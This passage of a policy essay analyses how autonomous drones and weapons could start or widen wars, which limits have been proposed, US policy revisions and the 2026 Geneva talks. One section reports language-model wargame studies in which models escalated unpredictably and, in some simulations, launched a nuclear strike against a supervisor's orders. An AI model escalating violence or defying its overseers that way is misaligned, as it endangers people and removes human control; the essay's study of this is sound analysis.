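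These cases show that people can catch a machine's errors, but not that an uncaught error leads to war. Governments have tolerated some terrible errors. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran did not go to war with the United States, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq. Iran was exhausted by then, and a stronger country might have responded differently. The last column of the table depends mainly on politics, and the 1-in-20 figure could easily be ten times too high or too low.

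Another objection, from Horowitz, is that armed forces have good reasons to test software thoroughly and keep people in charge during a crisis, because they want their weapons to work and their leaders want to control escalation. A government can also remove most of the risk by forbidding drones to attack without approval until a war has begun. But Horowitz expects automation bias to cause mistakes while a technology is new and users overrate it. His point about caution is strongest for nuclear warning systems, his main subject. An army that buys hundreds of thousands of drones will probably test each software update less carefully.

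### Machines that react to each other

A mistake by one machine may provoke another. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a severe crisis. Each swarm's software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack, and it may counter-attack because a swarm that waits could be destroyed. Sun glint mistaken for a rocket flame, or a sudden manoeuvre, might start the exchange.

The argument requires both sides to have such weapons and to let them return fire without approval. It also assumes that neither side can test its software against the other's, which is realistic because armies keep their software secret. Finally, the exchange has to do serious damage before leaders can stop it. Scharre stressed this last condition in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), where he measured the danger of an autonomous weapon by the harm it could do before a person regained control.

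Software outside the military has already produced runaway exchanges. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using programs that set the price of an out-of-print biology textbook based on each other's price. One program charged about 0.998 times its rival's price, while the other charged about 1.27 times. Each rule made some sense on its own, but together they raised both prices by about 27% every round, until the book was listed at $23.7 million.

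Armed exchanges could follow the same arithmetic. Suppose side A's software answers every attack with a times as many shots as it received, and side B's answers with b times as many. After k rounds the exchange has grown by a factor of

(ab)^k

After 20 rounds, the exchange is 38 times its original size if ab is 1.2, and about 1% of its original size if ab is 0.8. Whether the fighting grows therefore depends on how the two sides have programmed their responses, not on how fast they respond. Speed determines whether anyone can change the programming in time. At one round an hour, leaders have most of a day before round 20, but at one round every five seconds they have less than two minutes.

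An outside authority can interrupt runaway trading in a financial market, but Altmann and Sauer point out that none could interrupt a runaway exchange between two hostile states. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs played an essential part, American share prices collapsed until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading.

The closest experimental evidence is a wargame that Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players handled a future crisis in East Asia with forces that included autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This result supports the argument only weakly, because it came from a single game, with no comparison game using only crewed forces,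 and the people who ran it had to decide how machines that don't yet exist would behave.

The main objection is that weapons take time to reach their targets. ECFR's *Flash Wars* expects autonomous weapons to make war faster than people can follow, but notes that physical limits slow things down everywhere except in cyberspace. Two groups of drones 15 kilometres apart, each flying towards the other at 90 kilometres an hour, take five minutes to meet. A drone that destroys itself on impact can also attack only once, so a swarm of them is soon used up. Rapid exchanges are more plausible between ships with automatic guns and missiles than between the small drones common in Ukraine. Altmann and Sauer themselves accept that the mechanism doesn't apply when only one side has autonomous weapons.

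Five minutes may still not be enough for two governments to work out what is happening, and even if it is, they may not use the time well. In an invented scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, leaders program "red lines" into their drone fleets to look tough during negotiations. One violation sets off an automatic response that crosses another line, and leaders who want to stop the fighting fear looking weak. The scenario isn't evidence, but it illustrates how slow human politics could keep a fast exchange going.

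A government might hand such decisions to machines to keep up with the pace of combat or with a rival. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events outpace human reactions, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to do so. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), argues that faster combat makes human supervisors a liability. But fighting at machine speed can make a country lose sooner as well as win sooner, as Horowitz points out in NTI's *Risky Business*. Faster software can sometimes give leaders more time to think, by recognising a real missile launch earlier.

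### Going to war with fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders who send machines instead of soldiers risk fewer deaths on their own side, and so face less opposition at home. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues think this makes war more likely in two ways (*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, 2024). A strong country can invade or intervene in a weak one with less domestic backlash. Two equally strong countries may start small clashes that neither would have risked with crews on board, and one of these may grow into a larger war.

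Better engineering doesn't solve this problem, because leaders have more reason to rely on the weapons as they become more capable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more wars even if autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They also expect some weaker countries to turn to terrorism and assassination, because those countries could no longer deter an invader by killing its troops.

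Altmann and Sauer report no experiment of their own, but cite wargames that the Center for a New American Security ran in 2016 as confirmation that leaders are more likely to use force with uncrewed systems in situations where they would have hesitated to send crewed ones. Leaders would understandably find drones tempting because they put no crew at risk. But casualties are only one of the things that hold governments back, and they don't always do so. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses.

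A stronger objection is that drones may make incidents more common but less dangerous. Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave groups of national security professionals a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Some groups lost a drone and others lost an aircraft with a crew. The groups that lost a drone escalated less. This is better evidence than the RAND game because the study was designed to compare the two cases, although the players knew that their choices wouldn't kill anyone.

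An incident on 20 June 2019 fits his result. An Iranian missile destroyed an American Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said he had learned that about 150 people would probably die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a nearby American patrol aircraft with 35 people on board.

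Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it within days. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Many things had changed in those six months, so the contractor's death can't explain the whole difference between the two responses. But Trump had declined to order an air strike over the loss of a drone that cost well over $100 million, and it is hard to believe he would have reacted the same way if it had carried a crew and they had died.

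Both the incident and the wargame concern people's reactions to losing a drone. If an autonomous weapon sinks a patrol boat, the victims are human and this reason for restraint disappears. Even for lost drones, the effect on the overall risk of war depends on two numbers:

expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each one escalates

If drones triple the number of incidents, they reduce the risk of war only if each incident is less than a third as likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg's wargames address the likelihood of escalation, but nobody has a good estimate of how drones affect the number of incidents.

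### Attacks that nobody may have ordered

A country that is attacked tries to work out what the attacker wants. An attack by a crewed ship usually means that somebody gave an order, even if it was only the captain. If the attack came from an autonomous weapon, the country may not know whether it was policy or a software error. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* outlines Horowitz's 2019 analysis of how the speed of these weapons, weaker human control over them, and uncertainty about what they can do and how their software works might affect crises.

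A simple calculation shows the effect. Let o be the chance that a rival's leaders order an attack in a given week, and m the chance of a mistaken attack in a week when they don't. After an attack, the probability that leaders ordered it is

o / (o + (1 − o)m)

| Illustrative case | Chance of an order (o) | Chance of a mistake (m) | Probability that leaders ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted weapons | 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
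| Autonomous weapons | 1% | 2% | 34% |
| Autonomous weapons, and a rival who expects to get away with it | 5% | 2% | 72% |

In the second row the victim has a good reason to wait and ask questions, so uncertainty may prevent a war. Something like this happened in 2019, when Trump suggested that someone "loose and stupid" might have shot down the Global Hawk by mistake. Iran openly said the shootdown was deliberate, but the idea of a mistake still gave him a reason not to retaliate.

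The excuse may not last, as the third row shows. A government that learns it can attack and blame the software may do so more often, and its victims will stop believing the explanation. A real accident could then start a war because nobody believes it was an accident.

Governments already struggle to tell whether an incursion by ordinary drones is deliberate. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, Russia said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland, and Trump said it could have been a mistake. The drones might have strayed because of jamming, or Russia might have been testing NATO's defences. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and the incident did not escalate further. If those drones had been programmed to find and attack fuel tanks on their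 own, they might have found some in Poland.

Victims may also fail to identify the country responsible, which could bring a third state into the conflict. After drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and Iran denied it. Hitting these fixed sites did not require software that selects targets. But a drone that never contacts an operator gives investigators no radio signal to trace, and one built from commercially available parts may be hard to link to any government.

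Machines can also miss signals that people send. If the captain of a warship turns away during a stand-off to show that he wants to calm things down, an officer watching him may understand, but a drone's software still detects a ship that matches its target profile. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signs that an opponent is backing down. The players in their game did find a new way to signal resolve, by changing the autonomy settings of their forces. That works only if the other side can see the change, and Altmann and Sauer warn that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside.

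Governments have handled ambiguous incidents by talking to each other before, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for that purpose after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A call helps most when the government that sent the weapon knows what the weapon did. After an attack by a drone with no communications link, officials in both governments might have to guess what happened.

### Pressure to strike first

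A government may start a war it would rather avoid because it thinks the enemy is about to attack and that waiting would be worse. Suppose striking first would cost it F, being struck first would cost it S, and continued peace would cost nothing. If q is the chance that the enemy will attack, striking first looks better when

q > F / S

Suppose a government expects to lose 50 units in a war it starts (F), 60 in a war the enemy starts (S), and nothing if there is no war. Striking first then reduces its expected losses only if it is more than 83% sure that the enemy will attack. If cheap drones could destroy most of its forces on the ground, S might rise to 200, and the threshold would fall to 25%. The enemy can do the same calculation, so each side's fear of attack gives the other more reason to fear one.

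Altmann and Sauer think swarms would strengthen this pressure because they risk few lives, cost little and are hard to stop. A swarm could disable a nuclear missile without destroying it, by attacking antennas, sensors or air intakes. Even if an attacker had little confidence in such a strike, the possibility of one could make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

Operation Spiderweb is the best evidence of this vulnerability, because inexpensive drones destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. It is also evidence against the idea that such losses quickly lead to nuclear war. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia kept its missiles and submarines, so Russia had little reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate. A similar attack on a country with a smaller arsenal, during a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, could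 be far more dangerous.

An attacker would have to find nearly all of an enemy's weapons to remove its ability to retaliate. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survive is about 0.6%. Five launchers could destroy several cities. These odds would change if the launchers shared a weakness, because a sensor that can find one launcher under its camouflage may be able to find them all.

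Horowitz doubts that attackers will get close to 95%. They would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country and pass their positions to weapons that take time to arrive, and the launchers would have moved by then. Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones have limited power, communicate poorly and must stay quiet, and an attacker would need very many sensors even to watch the narrow passages that some submarines must use.

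Part of Horowitz's objection assumes that a distant headquarters directs the strike. A drone that attacks a launcher as soon as it finds it doesn't have to report the position and wait. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that seawater blocks the signals needed to control underwater drones remotely. Autonomy could therefore help with some of the delays Horowitz describes, though it wouldn't solve the problems of power, noise or numbers. For now, a successful disarming strike by drones against a large nuclear power looks very unlikely.

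Fear of an attack on nuclear forces could be dangerous even if the attack would fail. Horowitz argues that countries are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they lack confidence that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. They might prepare to launch as soon as a warning appears, or let local commanders decide whether to launch, and either would make a false alarm more dangerous. Fast conventional war could lead them to take similar risks if they feared losing before their leaders could make decisions. Horowitz replies that nuclear states have long planned for rapid conventional defeat, but he considers this reply weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one could look like an attack on the other. Cheap drones that could reach those systems would add to the confusion.

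### Why studies of language models say little about drones

People often cite experiments with language models as evidence that autonomous weapons would escalate conflicts. In the best-known experiment, from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), language models played the leaders of invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

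*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models Rivera and colleagues tested escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. The paper also describes work by Xu and colleagues (2025), who found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better reasoning didn't prevent it, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

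The results may depend a good deal on how researchers set up the game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same kind of wargame, with 27 actions over 14 days, in which two simple interventions reduced escalation. This is encouraging for using such models as advisers, but the results are early and come from a simulation.

The models in these experiments read descriptions of world events and chose policies for a whole country, without controlling any weapons. A drone's recognition software compares camera images with a target profile and can't make policy decisions. The drone may attack a fishing boat because it looks like a patrol craft. We can't estimate how often drones make this error from how aggressive or peaceful a language model's policy choices are.

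The studies would matter more if governments let language models advise leaders or direct whole fleets. The Russian freelancers' swarm design, with its small onboard language model, brings the two kinds of software closer together. But deciding what one drone does next is a very different task from running a country for two weeks, so researchers would have to test it separately.

### How much of the danger comes from target selection

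Suppose the same crises took place with the same number of drones, but a person chose every target.

| Route to conflict | What would remain | What target selection by software adds |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken attack | Human errors, as on the Vincennes | Nobody checks the particular target, and without a link nobody can call off the attack |
| Machines that react to each other | Exchanges between automatic defences | Mobile weapons that can start or continue an exchange without approval |
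| Fewer soldiers at risk | Almost all of the temptation | Operations where links fail, with forces larger than the available pilots could control |
| Attacks that are hard to interpret | Doubt about who sent a drone, and whether it strayed | Doubt about whether anyone chose what it hit |
| Pressure to strike first | Attacks on airfields, ports and other known positions | Searches for mobile launchers and submarines out of contact |

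Comparatively good evidence suggests that states are more tempted to use force when their own people are out of danger. Onboard target selection adds very little to that temptation, because the pilot of an ordinary drone is already far from danger. Exchanges of fire between machines depend heavily on autonomy, but the evidence for them is one wargame and some analogies from commerce. They also require two well-equipped opponents that have both let their weapons fire freely.

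For a mistaken attack to start or widen a conflict, one side needs only a weapon that searches for targets without a communications link, an ordinary rate of error, and a nearby rival that is already suspicious. A drone like the one in the Zaporizhzhia strike could stray across a NATO border and attack the first fuel tank it recognised, and the government that launched it might not know about the attack until it was in the news.

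## Which limits have been proposed and which risks each would reduce

Governments, campaigners and the ICRC have proposed requiring a person to approve each target, limiting the area a weapon can search, and setting up telephone lines between governments. Human approval might, for example, stop a stray drone before it hit a fuel tank. A limit on the search area would help too, provided the drone could still determine its location. A telephone line would help only after the strike. The proposals also differ in what an army would give up and in whether anyone outside that army could check compliance.

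| Limit | Risks it would reduce most | Military cost | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Wrong targets in unfamiliar conditions; one fault across a fleet | Low, unless "unpredictable" covers most recognition software | Hardly, because armies keep test results secret |
| Ban on targeting people | Attacks on people who are surrendering or wounded; massacres | High in a war against infantry, low at sea | Partly, from captured software |
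| Limits on area, duration and target type | Mistaken matches; incidents near borders | Highest for finding trucks in unknown places | Partly, from where and when attacks happen |
| Required human approval | Most of what software target selection adds | High where jamming cuts links | Only with trustworthy records |
| Working link, or self-deactivation | Attacks after the situation has changed | High for a link, low for a time limit | Partly, because a link needs hardware |
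| Testing and senior review | Recognition errors; shared faults | Delay and money | Mainly by a country's own auditors and legislators |
| Crisis agreements | Incidents that grow into wars | Low | Mostly, because each side can watch the other |

None of these limits would do much to reduce the risk that leaders find war more tempting when few of their own soldiers are in danger, since piloted drones already let them fight that way.

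### What each limit would stop

The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Commanders have reason to accept the first ban, since they don't want weapons whose effects they can't foresee, but a weapon's predictability depends on where it is used. Software that works well in one place may do much worse in another, as the tests in New Zealand and Utah showed. A useful rule would have to confine each weapon to conditions in which its army had tested it, because otherwise every government could declare its own weapons predictable.

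Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). This would help protect wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom weapons that rely on recognition software may still attack. It would also cover the weapons most useful for massacres. The UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals may increasingly get hold of weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons. A ban could reduce the supply of mass-produced weapons that might reach terrorists, even though terrorists themselves would ignore it.

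The ban would be a considerable military disadvantage in Ukraine, where drones attack infantry. It would also leave a large risk in place, because it would still allow attacks on objects, and a drone sent to attack trucks kills the drivers. The ban would have allowed the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose target was apparently an object.

Limits on area and duration would restrict a much wider range of attacks, but their value depends on how strict they are. The CCW already sets numerical limits for mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Under its 1996 rules, no more than 10% of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. States could likewise set a maximum search time for drones and a maximum share that may fail to stop on time. The search limit would barely restrict a small drone whose battery soon runs down, but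 it would matter more for sea drones that lie in wait.

Requiring a drone to abort when it loses contact with its operator is much stricter than setting a time limit. It makes the drone useless wherever the enemy jams communications, which is where armies most want onboard target selection. A time limit restricts armies less but also reduces risk less, because it only stops the drone from acting on very old information from its planners.

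Requiring human approval would turn an autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one and so remove most of the added danger. It is also the easiest limit to satisfy in form only. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." A rule would have to guarantee the person enough time and information to reject a target, and provide a way to check afterwards whether they had both.

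Crisis agreements are less demanding for armies. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems, in which rivals could set areas where such weapons may not search and promise to report any that stray. These rules suit machines fairly well, because it is easier to program a drone to stay 20 kilometres from a border than to recognise that a captain wants to calm things down. But they depend on rivals still talking to each other, and they would do little to protect civilians once a war had begun.

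### American rules and their revision

The United States does not require a person to approve every target. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before the military starts using them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target.

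The directive deals sensibly with software updates. If a modification makes an ordinary weapon autonomous, the weapon needs the full review, so a maker can't add target selection to a last-mile drone as routine maintenance. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. This should catch at least some cases where an army uses existing software in unfamiliar terrain.

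The exemptions are broad, though. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review if nobody intends to use them autonomously. Nor do weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or other drones under an operator's supervision, as long as they attack only objects. The exemption for defending drones is a concern, because two supervised fleets protecting themselves from each other could plausibly start a rapid exchange of fire. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, according to the AGORA database of AI laws.

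Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The best recent evidence is a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on 10 of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, summarised in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, not all of them were weapons, and the principles come from a 2021 memo rather than the directive. But a review system needs staff, and the office that teaches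 the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and asked for annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit human judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September. On 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's policy, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December.

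The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV republished its report. The doctrine predicts a shift from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply describes current practice, which the department can change much more easily than it could change a law.

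The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the review process into law. Its draft defence bill, approved on 10 June, would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The register may be the most useful part, because it would count errors. However, the bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and would give much of the work to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

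The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to get autonomous weapons into use faster. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and planners want it operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange" with cheap uncrewed weapons. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command himself, but some of its intended budget powers may need legislation. A single command could enforce one testing standard across the services. It could also put more pressure on testers to approve weapons, because its mission statement is about speed and numbers.

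### Ukraine and Britain

RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukraine's stated policy is for people to make the final decision to strike, and that drone makers there expect this to continue even as scouting drones fly without operators. The fully autonomous tests in Crimea suggest that the policy has exceptions or that the ministry does not always follow it.

In December 2023, the British House of Lords committee that heard Russell's evidence called for a working definition of autonomous weapons and faster progress towards an international instrument, binding or not. The government declined to adopt a definition. Without one, Parliament can't easily tell which weapons a promise of human control covers.

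### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026 to decide what should follow their experts' report. Early on 21 November, they gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews. The parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

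Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in Geo News.

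In the Guardian's account, which Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* relays, diplomats distinguished between the opponents, accusing Russia of deliberate delay but saying the American delegates had looked for a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Ukraine, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. China may be less willing to accept limits than this suggests, because in 2018 it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify.

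The CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block an agreement that the other 127 want. The month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. States could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably finish sooner and get stricter rules, but several of the countries that make the most weapons would probably not join.

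Supporters of a new treaty argue that autonomous weapons raise problems that were not foreseen when the existing rules were written. Some opponents reply that humanitarian law already suffices, and it does apply whether a pilot or a program picks the target. A consensus text might also end up weaker than existing law, or give the impression that anything it doesn't mention is allowed.

But existing law suffices only if people agree on what it requires, and the ICRC and Sari disagree about whether software may verify a target after launch. A new legal instrument could settle that question. Humanitarian law also mostly governs how people fight once a war has begun. It has no rule on how many autonomous weapons a country may build, or on how close to a rival's ships they may search in peacetime, so it does little to reduce the risks from scale or escalation.

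A UN draft would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike, but American and Russian delegates removed that requirement before the conference, RBC-Ukraine reports. The requirement would have gone further than current American policy.

### When only the software differs

Inspectors can count or measure missiles, but a permitted drone and a prohibited one may have identical hardware. Even if inspectors found permitted software on every drone in a warehouse, the army could load a different version the next day, so the inspection would prove very little about which software the drones would run in a war.

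Rules are easier to check when violations are visible in the hardware. If every drone had to carry a working radio link to an operator, a drone built without an antenna would break the rule, and a photograph could prove it. But a drone with an antenna could still be flown without anyone using the link.

Captured drones offer another check, provided the software survives and investigators can read it. If a share v of an army's drones carries prohibited software and the enemy examines n drones at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

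1 − (1 − v)^n

If 5% of the fleet breaks the rule, there is a 99.4% chance that 100 readable drones will include at least one violator. If only ten drones in 100,000 break it, the chance is about 1%. Routine cheating would therefore be hard to hide, but a small test like the one near Chasiv Yar would probably escape notice. Encryption could make the method unworkable, and the enemy has an obvious motive to invent violations.

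Protected logs would let inspectors examine individual attacks. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed that armies record each attack, including evidence of the human decision. The army would compute a hash from the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and deposit the hash outside its own control. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would show inspectors that record, keeping its others secret, and the inspectors would recompute the hash. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the deposit.

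A hash can't show that the original record was genuine or that the army recorded every attack. But logs suit this rule well, because a pilot selects a semi-autonomous drone's target before lock-on, while the link still works. The ground station can therefore save the video and the command even if the drone is destroyed. States could agree to treat an attack with no such record as suspect. The army would then have to show that a person chose the target, instead of investigators having to prove from wreckage that no one did. Logs could also reveal that someone had approved each target after only three seconds.

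Few armies would open such records to an enemy during a war. It is more realistic to expect them to start with their own courts, auditors and allies. Domestic record-keeping of the kind the Senate committee proposes would at least create records that could be inspected later. Even domestic oversight depends on working institutions, however. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May that a senior committee on civilian harm had stopped meeting and that funding for a database on such harm had ended, according to Military Times.

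### Is restraint pointless if the enemy won't reciprocate?

In his memorandum, Trump asserts that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight." The April targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances as one reason American forces may need completely autonomous systems. On this view, an army will lose more battles if it keeps its pilots in the loop and the enemy doesn't.

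Whether that is true depends on the limit. Let c be the military cost of a limit, b its benefit to the army that adopts it alone, and m the additional benefit if the rival adopts it as well. An army should adopt the limit whatever its enemy does if

b > c

and only in return for the same restraint if

b < c < b + m

Testing probably passes the first test, because badly tested weapons kill the army's own people, as the Patriot batteries did. Keeping autonomous drones away from a rival's ships may be worthwhile only if the rival does the same. Requiring human approval under heavy jamming could fail both tests from a general's point of view, but c and b here don't count the civilians it might save. An attacker still has legal duties towards civilians when the enemy breaks the rules.

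The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows that many countries will give up a weapon even when major military powers don't agree to do the same. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Even the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

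The landmine treaty also shows when countries abandon such limits. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it after Russia mined large parts of Ukraine. Ukraine can't legally complete a withdrawal during the war, so it said it was suspending its obligations. The United States agreed in 2024 to send it mines. Recorded annual casualties worldwide had risen to 5,757 by 2023. The treaty did not hold among the countries most afraid of a neighbour that had never joined, but it held best among those that did not expect to need mines soon, and this still spared many people.

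The ban on blinding lasers has lasted better. Parties to the CCW agreed on it in 1995, the year a Chinese company advertised such a weapon at an arms fair and the United States cancelled a programme of its own. The ban does not provide for inspections, yet Russia, China and the United States all joined, and no army is known to have used these weapons widely since. Armies gave up little, because they had other ways to disable soldiers and could keep their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs.

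Software that selects targets resembles mines more than blinding lasers, because it is cheap and useful and some armies already have it. A country next to Russia has good reason to doubt that a complete ban would hold. Narrower limits have better prospects, especially where armies would give up little by accepting them or where few armies depend on the weapon yet. The ban on targeting people may still be such a limit, but probably not for long. The differences among the supposed adversaries also matter. China at least said it was open to a protocol, and American officials said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in the same week as the Geneva talks, according to Antena 3.

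### Developers who refuse

Some companies have set limits themselves. In January Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. NDTV reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, while the company continued to supply AI for other military work, including the operations in Iran.

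A refusal like this addresses only part of the problem, because most drones recognise targets with much smaller programs than Anthropic's language models, and many people can train those. A government can also look for another supplier. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and other companies carried on the work. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

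The June memorandum makes refusals harder to sustain. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the administration's policy, though agencies may grant limited exceptions. There is a fair argument for this: elected governments, not company executives, should decide how a country defends itself, and a supplier that could switch off software during a battle would be dangerous. But a supplier that warns its customer before signing that the software isn't reliable enough does not pose that danger, and the customer would be wise to check whether the warning is true.
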